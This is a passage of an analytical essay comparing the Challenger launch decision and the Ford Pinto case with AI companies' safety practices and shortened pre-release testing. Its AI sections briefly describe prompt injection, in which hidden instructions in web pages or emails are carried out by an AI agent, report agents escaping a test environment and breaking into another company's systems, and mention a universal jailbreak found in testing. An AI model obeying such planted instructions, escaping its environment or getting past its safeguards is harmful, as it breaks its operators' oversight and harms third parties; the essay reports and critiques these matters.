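The managers had also received explicit warnings. NASA's list of critical parts gave loss of mission, vehicle and crew as the effect of a leak at the joint. But bad news tended to be shortened or left out as it moved up to senior managers. Thiokol's 18-page analysis of the damage from the cold flight in January 1985 became a single page for the top-level review, and that page did not mention temperature. NASA required Marshall to tell the managers of the shuttle program about launch constraints, but they apparently never learned of the one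 on the O-rings. In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although nobody had solved it. Thiokol's Brian Russell told the Commission that he made the request because he "was asked to do it."

According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, the Commission's view was that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. These are very different accusations, because a manager who knew was gambling and one who only should have known was making a mistake.

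A calculated gamble would also have made little sense, because losing a shuttle and its crew would hurt NASA far more than waiting for warmer weather. If a loss is a thousand times as bad as a delay, a calculating manager would launch only if he thought the chance of a loss was below about one in a thousand. So even a ruthless manager must have thought the risk was small, unless he cared only about his own career and expected to escape the blame.

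### How damage became normal

Vaughan used more than 200,000 documents from NASA and its contractors to trace decisions about the boosters from 1977 onward. She found a gradual process she calls the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to treat a warning sign as normal because no disaster has followed.

The process began among the engineers and managers who worked on the boosters. They expected a new and reusable spacecraft to come back with some damage. When they found damage, they treated it as an increased risk. Then they looked for a local cause, fixed it, ran tests and classed the risk as acceptable again. The next time, they compared the new damage with what they had already accepted. Because the damage grew in small steps, no single flight seemed to be reason enough to stop.

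Production pressure affected what seemed reasonable to the engineers. They knew they did not fully understand why the joints worked, but stopping all flights for months of tests seemed out of proportion to the problem. They also followed the prescribed procedures carefully, which reassured them that their conclusions were sound.

NASA assigned reviewers to find flaws in the engineers' conclusions, and they questioned the engineers aggressively. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, and the reviewers depended on the booster group for information about the boosters. They could criticize the analysis they were shown but were unlikely to notice that a basic assumption was wrong. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that the way an organization divides its work keeps information from people even when nobody is hiding it.

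On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers hurried to finish before midnight, when expensive launch preparations would begin, and NASA managers noticed errors in their charts. The call had no video, and during the break the people in Alabama and Florida could not hear that the engineers still objected. The engineers did not know that people at the other sites expected the launch to be cancelled. According to Vaughan, all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the call expecting more damage to the boosters but no catastrophe. The one who feared a catastrophe had said nothing during the call because he thought it was not his place to speak.

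She concludes that the disaster "resulted from mistake, not misconduct", and that nobody broke any rules in deciding to launch.

### Which facts fit which explanation

The engineers' failure to make full use of the temperature data is hard to explain as part of a gamble. The people on the call compared only the flights with damage, which showed no clear pattern with temperature. Including the undamaged flights made the pattern obvious. The Commission found that O-rings had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. Boisjoly and his colleagues had these data and badly wanted to stop the launch, but they didn't make this comparison, an error that weakened their case even though they were right. Two Commission investigators who were not engineers made the comparison after the accident.

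Thiokol's reversal fits the idea of a gamble better. Mason testified that the managers had learned during the break that a ring could still seal with 0.125 inches cut out of it, but that was little help in judging how cold rubber would seal. What had changed was that an important customer was unhappy. The managers then decided without polling the engineers. Still, Lund said he lost track of who had to prove what, which sounds more like confusion than a calculated gamble.

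Vaughan's claim that nobody broke a rule is open to challenge. According to the Commission, NASA required Marshall to report the launch constraint to the shuttle program's managers, and Marshall did not. Vaughan replies in general terms that the actions the Commission took for violations conformed to NASA's rules, but her article, which summarizes a much longer book, does not discuss the constraint. She may well be right about the waivers, since Marshall's definition allowed staff to lift a constraint if they had good enough reasons to think the problem would not recur on the next flight. That does not excuse the failure to report the constraint, but even this breach need not have been cynical. A manager who thought the problem was under control might have seen no point in reporting it, which would make the breach a mistaken circumvention.

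Vaughan also writes that most launches had no booster anomalies and that the damage seemed random. This describes the early years well. Of the first nine flights, two showed signs of hot gas at the O-rings, and another lost its boosters at sea. But in 1985, by the Commission's figures, eight of nine flights showed signs of hot gas. By then the signal was strong, and the staff had a theory that predicted it. Vaughan could answer that this is what she means by normalization. Even Boisjoly had accepted flights in ordinary weather, because tests suggested that the secondary ring would work in the first fraction of a second after ignition.

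It is also hard to be sure that anyone was sincere. After a disaster, people have good reason to say they believed everything was fine. Vaughan partly avoids this problem by relying on documents from before the accident, but the people who signed official documents may still have had private doubts.

Vaughan accepts that some organizations do calculate amorally. She cites Peter Grabosky's study of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, which found evidence in only two that costs and benefits had been carefully weighed. She also describes electrical equipment executives who fixed prices knowing it was illegal, but did not see it as deviant because it was normal in their industry. In their case, normalization and deliberate violation occurred together.

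Flying for years with damaged seals looks like a shared mistake. The decision on the last evening also looks like a mistake, though a customer's displeasure made it much more likely. Failing to report the constraint was probably a violation.

### What penalties can and cannot do

A larger penalty will lead a manager who knowingly gambles to take fewer risks, but it has no effect on one who sincerely believes that a launch is safe, because he does not expect a disaster. Vaughan still thinks that people should answer for the harm they cause. But if an organization fires the manager and changes nothing else, the next manager will face the same schedule and depend on the same incomplete information. A large fine may make matters worse by adding to the financial pressure. Vaughan links the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 to a similar decision process in her preface to a later edition of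 *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015).

Vaughan would rather have regulators visit often, since outsiders may notice what insiders take for granted. She also suggests that regulators require organizations to improve how information reaches the top, protect whistleblowers, and set goals that their resources allow them to meet. Regulators would keep penalties in reserve.

Vaughan overstates the contrast between the two remedies, because managers can be penalized for an omission as well as for a disaster. A manager who thinks an explosion is out of the question still knows whether he has reported a launch constraint. If he could be fired for not reporting one, he would probably report it, whatever he thought about the O-rings.

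Some evidence suggests that penalties do not work mainly through calculation. Scholz (1997) notes that safety improved at American workplaces after OSHA, the federal safety regulator, penalized them, but the size of the penalty made little difference. If managers were calculating, larger penalties should have had more effect. Perhaps the penalty mainly drew managers' attention to hazards they had stopped noticing. Scholz also reports that cooperative enforcement reduced injuries more than strategies based on deterrence. The question is not settled, and Simpson and van Rooij (2026), in *The Criminology of Regulation*, list both rational choice and the normalization of deviance among current approaches to corporate rule-breaking.

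### Are AI developers drifting in the same way?

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies show the same organizational pattern as NASA before the *Challenger* launch. It also draws on the Three Mile Island accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. It identifies four mechanisms: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy, and the erosion of independent oversight. The paper's evidence that these mechanisms operate in AI companies is uneven.

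They cite competition between a handful of companies and between the United States and China as evidence of production pressure. Few people would dispute that this competition exists. But they also claim that the burden of proof has shifted onto those who urge caution, as it did at NASA. They support this claim with general works, including a mathematical model of an AI race and a 2014 book on superintelligence. A record of an actual release decision would have been much better evidence.

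They say companies gain false assurance by treating good benchmark scores and uneventful releases as proof of safety, even though models have passed tests while behaving in worrying ways that the tests did not cover. They also cite an incident from July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's systems. The incident is good evidence of danger, but it doesn't show that earlier successes had made anyone complacent.

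Their evidence for structural secrecy is that safety teams work apart from product teams and leadership, and that several safety researchers have resigned publicly, complaining that their companies put products first. These resignations may point to a different problem. In Vaughan's account, NASA's leaders did not know about the dispute over the O-rings. But if an AI company's leaders hear a researcher's objection and go ahead anyway, they have made an informed choice.

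Barkett and colleagues note that AI companies write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies. They compare this to the 737 MAX, where Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the regulator's behalf. The comparison is useful, but "erosion" is the wrong word because the AI industry never had strong outside oversight. If anything, California's law on safety frameworks has added some.

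A more basic weakness is that all three historical cases ended in disaster. Barkett and colleagues chose them because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that the cases show how the mechanisms work, not how often they lead to failure. But anyone deciding how worried to be needs to know that frequency. Suppose 3 of 100 hazardous organizations have a disaster, and all 3 had the four mechanisms beforehand. If 90 of the 100 have the mechanisms, finding them in a company raises its estimated risk only from 3% to 3.3%. If just 10 have them, it raises the estimate to 30%.

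Barkett and colleagues offer no comparison group that would show which of these is closer to the truth. They cite as support a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalization in every industry it covered, from oil and gas to health care. But the review also suggests that the mechanisms are common in organizations that mostly avoid catastrophe. NASA launched the shuttle 24 times before *Challenger* was lost, and Vaughan says that structural secrecy arises from conditions common to all organizations.

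Drift also requires an initial standard. NASA's engineers had expected no erosion, so anyone could later see how far they had moved from that expectation. AI developers have few such settled norms. Barkett and colleagues recognize this and argue that it makes things worse, because whatever companies happen to do becomes the standard. They may be right about the danger, but a company that never had a sound standard has not drifted away from one. In Reason's terms, this is closer to improvising without a rule. The remedy would then be to write good rules, whereas Barkett and colleagues doubt that merely adding rules will help.

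Barkett and colleagues propose using the companies' published safety frameworks to test whether they are learning or normalizing risk. Researchers would code each revision as stricter or more permissive and compare its date with the dates of other events. Revisions should follow new safety findings if companies are learning, but loosen over time and follow competitors' moves if they are normalizing risk. Nobody has yet published the results of such a test, and they might be hard to interpret, since a competitor's new model can be both a commercial threat and a source of safety findings. Barkett and colleagues admit that their present evidence is also consistent with organizations that are learning under difficult conditions.

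Several of their recommendations would make sense even if the diagnosis were wrong. They want companies to require new evidence of safety for each more capable system, instead of relying on its predecessor's record. They also want managers to answer safety objections in writing, and staff to be able to escalate those objections without going through the managers responsible for the launch. Under a rule like that, Boisjoly's objection would have reached people outside the meeting in Utah.

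### Trusting output because it worked last time

In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger used Vaughan's idea to argue that companies increasingly let AI models take consequential actions based on output known to be unreliable (*The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quoted by Willison). One danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email for a model to read and carry out. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, and companies relax or drop human checks because "it worked last time". The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the *Challenger* commission, used almost the same words about the O-rings when he compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette.

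Rehberger's version avoids the problem of the missing norm, because computer security has long had a rule against trusting input from strangers. A company can count how many of its agents' actions a person still approves, but a fall in that number would not be enough to show normalization, since models may have become harder to trick. The company would also need to know how often deliberate attacks succeed in its own tests. If that rate stayed the same while the company removed approvals, it would be normalizing the risk as NASA did.

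A record without incidents is also less reassuring for AI agents than it was for the shuttle. Attackers may leave agents alone until the agents control enough money or data to be worth the effort, whereas the risk from weather did not depend on how valuable a flight was.

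## The Ford Pinto: what the cost-benefit memo did and did not decide

In Vaughan's account, the managers who launched *Challenger* did not think they were gambling. The usual example of managers who did is those at Ford, which sold a small car called the Pinto in the 1970s. Its fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a collision from behind could puncture it and start a fire. Ford wrote its famous cost-benefit memo about three years after production of the Pinto began, and not, as most people have heard, to work out whether paying for the deaths would be cheaper than an $11 repair. Other evidence against Ford is stronger but less well known.

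### The story in Mother Jones

Mark Dowie's *Pinto Madness*, published in Mother Jones in 1977, made the car notorious. Dowie reported that Lee Iacocca, the executive behind the Pinto, wanted a car that weighed no more than 2,000 pounds, cost no more than $2,000, and was ready in under 25 months instead of the usual 43. To save time, Ford prepared the factory machinery while engineers were still developing the car. By the time crash tests showed that the fuel tank ruptured easily, changing the design would have been expensive, and Ford went ahead with it.

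According to Dowie, Ford then lobbied for eight years against Standard 301, a federal rule on fuel leaks in crashes, because a cost-benefit analysis had shown that safer tanks were not worth the money. The analysis weighed an $11 improvement against 180 burn deaths a year, valued at $200,000 each. Dowie estimated that Pinto fires had killed at least 500 people, and perhaps 900, who would otherwise have escaped serious injury. The Center for Auto Safety's *Attachments B* gives a shorter account, in which a study suggested it would be "cheaper" for Ford to pay for burn deaths and injuries than to modify the tank.

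One detail in the article fits this story badly. When Dowie asked whether anyone had told Iacocca about the unsafe tank, an engineer who had worked on the car replied, "Hell no", and said that person would have been fired. An executive whose staff are afraid to tell him about a danger may not be knowingly accepting it, though he is responsible for their fear.

### Checking the sum

Two Ford employees, Grush and Saunby, wrote the memo in 1973. This is their calculation:

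| Item | Number | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36,000,000 |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12,060,000 |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1,470,000 |
| Total benefit | | | $49,530,000 |
| Total cost of the change | 12,500,000 vehicles | $11 | $137,500,000 |

The multiplication is correct, and the costs are 2.8 times the benefits. The two totals are comparable because both cover one year. Annual U.S. sales of cars and light trucks were roughly 12.5 million, and the deaths and injuries are annual figures.

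The result depends heavily on the inputs. Mother Jones objected that burn injuries are much more common than burn deaths, and cited a burn specialist's estimate of ten to one. With 1,800 injuries at $67,000 each, the benefits rise to about $158 million and exceed the costs, although many of the extra injuries would presumably be less serious. The magazine also objected that a rubber bladder inside the tank would have cost only $5.08 per car. That lower price alone would not have changed the result, because the total would still have been $63.5 million, more than the memo's estimated benefits.

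The memo's result depends most on the value assigned to a life. With the other figures unchanged, the benefits of the change cover its cost once a life is valued at about $689,000, or roughly $5 million in today's money. The US Department of Transportation now uses a value of more than $13 million, so an analyst repeating the calculation today would recommend the change.

### What the memo was for

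Gary Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, challenged the popular story in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Overlawyered's *About auto litigation* (1999), from a blog critical of injury lawsuits, summarizes his findings. The memo covered American cars in general, not Pintos or Fords specifically, and it dealt with fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions. Ford wrote it for federal regulators and used their figure for the value of a life. The memo left out what Ford might have to pay in court.

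Some of this was already in Dowie's article. He wrote that Ford's director of automotive safety had attached the memo to a letter to the Department of Transportation. He also traced the $200,000 to a 1972 report by NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, which had put the figure at $200,725. He thought the agency had done so because the industry pressed it to name a price. But he believed that the $11 change would have prevented fires in rear-end collisions as well as rollovers, and Schwartz's reading damages his case most on this point.

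Grush and Saunby estimated losses to society and compared them with the cost to the whole industry. A regulator is supposed to assess a new rule this way, though Ford had an interest in the answer. A company working out whether deaths were cheaper than repairs would instead have estimated its own losses, such as court awards and lost sales.

The memo also came too late to affect the Pinto's original design, because Ford began producing the car in August 1970. At most it helped Ford resist regulation. The rear-impact requirements of Standard 301, which mattered most for the Pinto, applied only to 1977 and later models.

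Schwartz also doubted that the Pinto was unusually dangerous. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), an article on how people assign blame in the case, reports his figures:

| Measure | Pinto | Other vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents with fire, per million cars a year | 7.0 | 7.3 for compacts and subcompacts, 6.8 for all vehicles |
| Deaths from all causes, 1975 | 8.7% below the subcompact average | |
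| Deaths from all causes, 1976 | 4.7% below the subcompact average | |
| Rate of deaths in rear-end collisions with fire, 1975 to 1980 | 2.74 | 2.24 for other compacts |

The last row is the most relevant to the tank, and the Pinto did about 22% worse on it. Even that comparison is rough, because the other cars included the Volkswagen Beetle, which had no rear fuel tank, and the Pintos included later ones that Ford had improved. The federal accident data also did not separate people killed by fire from people killed by the impact.

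According to the encyclopedia entry *Ford Pinto*, NHTSA knew of 38 cases in which a Pinto's tank had leaked or caught fire after a rear impact, with 27 deaths and 24 burn injuries. The agency may have missed some cases, but Dowie's estimate would be right only if it had missed hundreds of deaths. The historian's blog Automobile and American Life (2016) fairly concludes that the Pinto was not exceptionally safe, but was not an outlier either.

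### A decision that nobody noticed making

The sociologists Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, go further than Schwartz. Using original documents and interviews, they argue that the Pinto was the routine outcome of separate units in the company each doing its own work, and that Ford never made a "decision" to market an unsafe car. They think the popular story overemphasizes decision-makers in one organization and ignores the industry and regulations around it.

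Dennis Gioia described how this can happen from his own experience at Ford. He joined in 1972 and was soon coordinating the company's recalls, with about a hundred campaigns running at once. In *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (1992), written after he had become a professor of management, he recalls reading reports of Pintos that caught fire after collisions at fairly low speeds and seeing the burned remains of one. He brought the problem to his colleagues in the recall office, and he joined them in voting against recommending a recall.

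Gioia explains this with the idea of a script, a mental template for what to look for in a familiar situation and how to respond. Staff had too many cases to think each one through, so they looked for problems that occurred often or parts that were clearly failing. There were few Pinto reports, and no part had broken before the crash, so the case did not fit the pattern and he moved on to the next one. His script did not include asking whether it was right to leave the cars on the road. He did not feel at the time that he was making an ethical choice, and he drove a Pinto himself, which he later sold to his sister.

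In Reason's terms, this is close to a rule-based mistake. The recall office's test works for a steering joint that snaps, but it misses a tank that is sound until another car hits it. Gioia wrote many years later, and an explanation based on scripts partly excuses him. But he also says he should have acted differently, and he is unlikely to have sold his sister a car he thought was a firetrap. We can learn little from his account about the people who approved the design in 1970, because they had information that a recall coordinator might never have seen.

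### What Ford knew

In May 1972 a Pinto stalled on a California freeway because of a faulty carburetor. A Ford Galaxie hit it from behind at somewhere between 28 and 37 miles per hour, and the Pinto burst into flames. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns a few days later. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe injuries. A jury awarded him about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million.

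The appeal judge, Tamura (1981), upheld that result in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* and described the evidence at length. Ford had crash-tested prototypes partly to see whether the Pinto would meet a proposed federal standard, which would have required a car to withstand a 20-mile-per-hour impact without significant fuel leakage. The prototypes failed. In one test at 21 miles per hour, the filler neck tore away from the fuel tank and a bolt on the axle housing punctured the tank. Modified cars passed similar tests.

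The fixes were cheap. A shield between the tank and the axle housing would have cost $2.35 a car. For $15.30, Ford could have added a stronger rear structure, a smooth axle housing, a better bumper and more space behind the axle. According to Tamura, these four changes would have made the tank safe when a car the size of the Galaxie hit the Pinto at 34 to 38 miles per hour, so they would probably have prevented this fire. Ford recalled about 1.4 million cars in 1978 and fitted a plastic shield to keep the bolts away from the tank. Mother Jones had reported that in a test before production began, a similar one-dollar piece of plastic kept the tank intact.

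A report that the court called exhibit 125 is the document that best fits the picture of an amoral calculator. Ford's engineers presented it in April 1971 at a meeting chaired by a vice president. It recommended waiting from 1974 until 1976 to add protective "flak suits" or bladders to the fuel tanks of the affected cars, at $4 to $8 each. Tamura's opinion puts the saving from the delay at $20.9 million in one place but quotes a passage from the report that gives $10.9 million. Ford built Gray's car six months after the meeting.

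Even this report is less cynical than it may sound. It was mainly about how to meet the proposed standard, and recent tests had suggested that smaller changes might be enough. The engineers hoped that further work would make the extra protection cheaper or unnecessary. But they treated safety as a matter of meeting a future rule on time and did not ask what would happen to people who bought the cars before then.

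Harley Copp, who had been in charge of Ford's crash tests, testified that the highest level of management knew the tank could rupture at low speeds and went ahead to save money. Copp had left Ford on bad terms. He said it had pushed him out for speaking up about safety, while Ford blamed absences and poor work. But Copp's successor admitted that the test results had gone up the chain of command, and engineers and managers had signed off on the car at each level up to Iacocca.

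Lee and Ermann could reply that signing off is the kind of routine they mean. A signature shows that someone approved the car, but he may not have thought about fires when he signed. This may explain the approval in 1970, but it explains April 1971 less well, because managers then discussed the delay and what it would save. They made a choice at that meeting, whether or not it felt important.

The court's account has its own bias, because appeal judges in such a case have to resolve conflicts in the evidence in favor of the side that won. The opinion therefore shows what the jury was entitled to believe, not necessarily what happened. Some of its details are doubtful. The court called the Pinto's bumper flimsier than any other American car's, but *Polishing up the Pinto* notes that a prosecution witness in a later criminal trial thought several rivals' bumpers were just as bad. That trial,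 held in Indiana in 1980, dealt with the narrower question of whether Ford had been reckless in failing to warn owners or repair cars already on the road, and the jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide.

### When a jury sees the analysis

Anyone who designs a car has to stop adding safety features at some point. Many readers of the memo were still horrified that anyone had put a price on a life at all, and a company that writes down its reasons for stopping may be treated worse than one that does not.

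The economist W. Kip Viscusi tested this in *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000). He gave nearly 500 jury-eligible adults short descriptions of a car maker whose vehicles had a defect that caused fatal burns. The company had decided against a safer design. In some versions it had first compared costs and benefits, and in others it had not. The value it placed on a life also varied.

Participants tended to award higher punitive damages when the company had done a cost-benefit analysis, and higher still when it had used a larger value for a life. That is perverse, because a company that values lives more highly will choose more safety. Viscusi attributes this to anchoring, in which people start from whatever number they have seen. If a company has written that a life is worth $3 million, a juror who wants to punish it will look for a figure well above that.

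These participants read a page or so and answered alone. Real jurors hear from both sides for weeks and then have to agree with each other, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. It also does not show how companies respond.

At the time of the Grimshaw trial, California law gave companies a reason to weigh a design's risks and benefits, but also a reason to avoid doing so. Two weeks before the case went to the jury, the state's supreme court had ruled in another case that a design could count as defective if the manufacturer failed to prove that its benefits outweighed its risks. But Tamura explains that punitive damages required proof that a company knew of the probable danger and deliberately failed to avoid it, and a written analysis is excellent proof of knowledge. According to *Polishing up the Pinto*, Schwartz believed that many companies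 were reluctant to do such analyses because jurors found them unconscionable.

Suppose two companies sell cars with the same weak fuel tank. One runs crash tests, estimates how many people will burn and records why it is keeping the design, while the other avoids testing. Their customers face the same danger, but the first company has created evidence that could ruin it. If its lawyers advise it to stop writing such things down, the company will take the same risk with less understanding, and investigators will find it harder to tell an error from a deliberate choice.

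The trial judge kept the Grush-Saunby memo out of evidence, so the jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages without seeing it. Jurors did hear Copp say that Ford weighed life and limb against profits, and the appeal court held this against the company. But the jurors also heard about failed crash tests and cheap repairs, which would have looked bad without any calculation. Overlawyered's *Responses to comments on yesterday’s McDonald’s coffee posts* therefore goes too far in claiming that Ford had to pay punitive damages merely because it had performed a cost-benefit calculation.

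One way out of the dilemma is to make the analysis compulsory. If a company must test its product and file an estimate of the risk, it gains nothing by staying ignorant, because failing to file is itself a violation. Courts could then punish companies for hiding an estimate or making an indefensible choice, but not for writing the estimate. Someone would still have to check the estimates, since companies would be tempted to file low ones.

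### Developers who state the odds in public

Ford's critics accused it of hiding a known danger, whereas some leaders of AI companies speak openly about the dangers of what they are building. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" with AI at 25%. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, said earlier that year that there was "only a 20% chance of annihilation". Both companies went on building more powerful models. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude calls AI potentially one of the most dangerous technologies in history and describes Anthropic's decision to develop it anyway as "a calculated bet".

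Grush and Saunby's memo used accident statistics to estimate what one specific change would save. The figures from Amodei and Musk are personal judgments about how a whole technology will turn out, whoever builds it, and they are not tied to any repair that the companies have declined to make. Anthropic's Risk Reports are closer to the memo in that they assess the dangers of the company's own models.

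Another difference is that Ford's customers chose to buy their cars, although they did not know the fuel tank was dangerous, while nobody can opt out of a 20% chance of human extinction. At the memo's $200,000 a life, that chance for eight billion people would be an expected loss of $320 trillion, well over twice what the world economy produces in a year.

But Anthropic argues that powerful AI is coming regardless, and that it is better to have developers at the frontier who care about safety. If that is right, the effect of its decision is only the amount by which its participation changes the 25%, which could even be a reduction. The public estimates do not include that change, so they cannot show whether the decision is a good one. They do mean that if a catastrophe happens, these leaders cannot say they never considered it possible.

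### How much risk Ford knowingly accepted

Some of Ford's managers knowingly accepted a risk in order to save money. They knew that the Pinto's tank could rupture in fairly slow collisions and that protection would cost a few dollars a car, and in 1971 they put off adding it. The case is famous for a stronger claim, that they expected hundreds of deaths and compared the cost of repairs with the cost of lawsuits, but there is no good evidence that they did either. Many of them may have thought that they were selling an ordinary small car, and the Pinto's overall fatality figures were in fact ordinary for a small car.

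Ford did not violate federal rules, since no rear-impact standard was yet in force. Tamura writes that the accepted practice among engineers was to redesign and retest a car that had failed, so Ford departed from a professional norm. But a tougher inspector could not have cited Ford for breaking Standard 301, and better crash tests would only have given its managers more information about a weakness they had already found.

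Stronger financial incentives might have changed Ford's decision. Ford expected to save at least $10.9 million by delaying the flak suits and bladders. The maximum federal penalty for a related series of safety violations was $800,000, and it did not apply until the standard took effect. Ford eventually had to pay Grimshaw $3.5 million in punitive damages, less than its profit from a day and a half in 1976.

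## Shortened safety testing at OpenAI, 2024 to 2026

Critics of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, say its testers get too little time to produce reliable results, whereas Ford's managers had crash-test results that warned them about the Pinto. Testers who skip steps because a launch date leaves them no choice would commit a situational violation, as the British Rail shunters did. Whether that label fits OpenAI depends on how long its testers had and what its rules required.

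### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that staff had fitted the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. The tests were the first big chance to apply OpenAI's new safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," said one of the three people who spoke anonymously to the newspaper.

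A member of the team that ran the tests agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" but said a week was enough to complete them. The team had held dry runs beforehand and had arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready. In April it had also agreed with company leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

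The two accounts disagree more about whether the testing was good enough than about what happened. Even the dismayed employees expected the model to pass, but it bothered them that OpenAI had treated its new procedure as an afterthought.

### Days for o3

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's safety testing had become shorter and less thorough. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the work said that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to assess new models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* compares the six months of testing for GPT-4 in 2023 with days for the new model o3. A current tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Windows Central reports that, according to one of the sources,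 some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, which describes the company's tests of those models, says that METR's work spanned 15 days, so "days" does not describe every tester's experience. The newspaper's sources may have belonged to other groups or meant the time they had with a nearly finished version.

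### Testing windows since then

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collects published testing times up to April 2026. An AI model did the research and a person checked only some of it, but the figures for GPT-4.5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.5 agree with those from METR, OpenAI, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. The Claude models in the table are Anthropic's, and the rest are OpenAI's.

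| Model | Released | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Mostly one week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (three weeks by METR's account) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Under a week |
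| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from about a week to three weeks during 2025, then fell to two. Outside testing periods have therefore varied since GPT-4o rather than steadily shrinking, though none comes near the six months reported for GPT-4. That figure is itself vague, because OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before GPT-4's launch but did not state in the system card how long they had the model.

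Anthropic has given outside testers no more time than OpenAI has, and sometimes less. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long. Google let outside groups test Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks" in early 2024.

These figures are incomplete. Companies choose what to disclose, and METR's (2026) report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol does not give the length of access. The time outsiders get is also weak evidence of how long a company's own staff spend on testing. OpenAI's promise after GPT-4o concerned its internal process, so the table cannot show whether the company kept it.

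### Tests on earlier versions

The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI ran some safety tests on checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and then developed those checkpoints further before release. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released.

The o3 system card gives each side some support. METR evaluated earlier checkpoints, but OpenAI says it also gave outside assessors the final launch candidates. METR had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the practice isn't uniform.

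Sometimes a company changes a model because testing has found a flaw. Before the release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert effort to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own campaigns with outside testers confirmed the fix. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not verify the final configuration. When a company fixes a flaw late, it releases a version that the people who found the flaw have not tested, unless it delays the launch so they can test it.

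This makes the complaint about checkpoints hard to act on. Testers who start early have more time, but the model they test will change. If they wait for the final version, they may have only days.

### Late documents at Google and xAI

Other developers have published their safety documents late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card, its equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. Google treated the first release as experimental. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its system card in August. It had also promised to finish its safety framework by May 2025 but missed that date.

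xAI's missed deadline is easier to classify than a short test, because the company had set the date itself and anyone could see that it had passed. Google had signed commitments at the White House in 2023 to report on significant new models, but they did not say how soon. In neither case was compliance impossible, since the company could have held the model back until the document was ready.

### Does "situational violation" fit?

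The shunters' violation was situational because a rule existed, they could not do the job while following it, and they knowingly broke it.

The GPT-4o tests probably do not meet the first of these conditions. The Preparedness Framework and the White House commitments required testing, but neither they nor British or American law set a minimum number of days. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI's later account of its work with outside testers, covers confidentiality, access and payment but gives no minimum period either. Staff might still have broken the framework by skipping a required test, but the Washington Post's sources did not mention any skipped tests.

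The second condition is disputed, because the team's representative says a week was enough. On the third, employees' complaints at the time show that they knew the work was rushed, but not that they thought it broke a rule. On this evidence, GPT-4o's testing was hurried work under a loose rule that left testers to decide how much checking was enough.

OpenAI reportedly stopped doing one kind of test, which is a better candidate for a violation. The company had committed to specialized tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons. These tests involve fine-tuning, which means giving a model extra training to bring out abilities that a malicious user might also bring out. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI had done this only with older and less capable models. The company says that there is no standard requirement for fine-tuning and that it documents what it does. If its commitment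 covered the newer models, leaving out the tests was a departure from it, and hardly an accidental one. OpenAI could have complied by spending more or launching later, so this would be a violation for the employer's benefit rather than a situational one.

### What the EU Code requires

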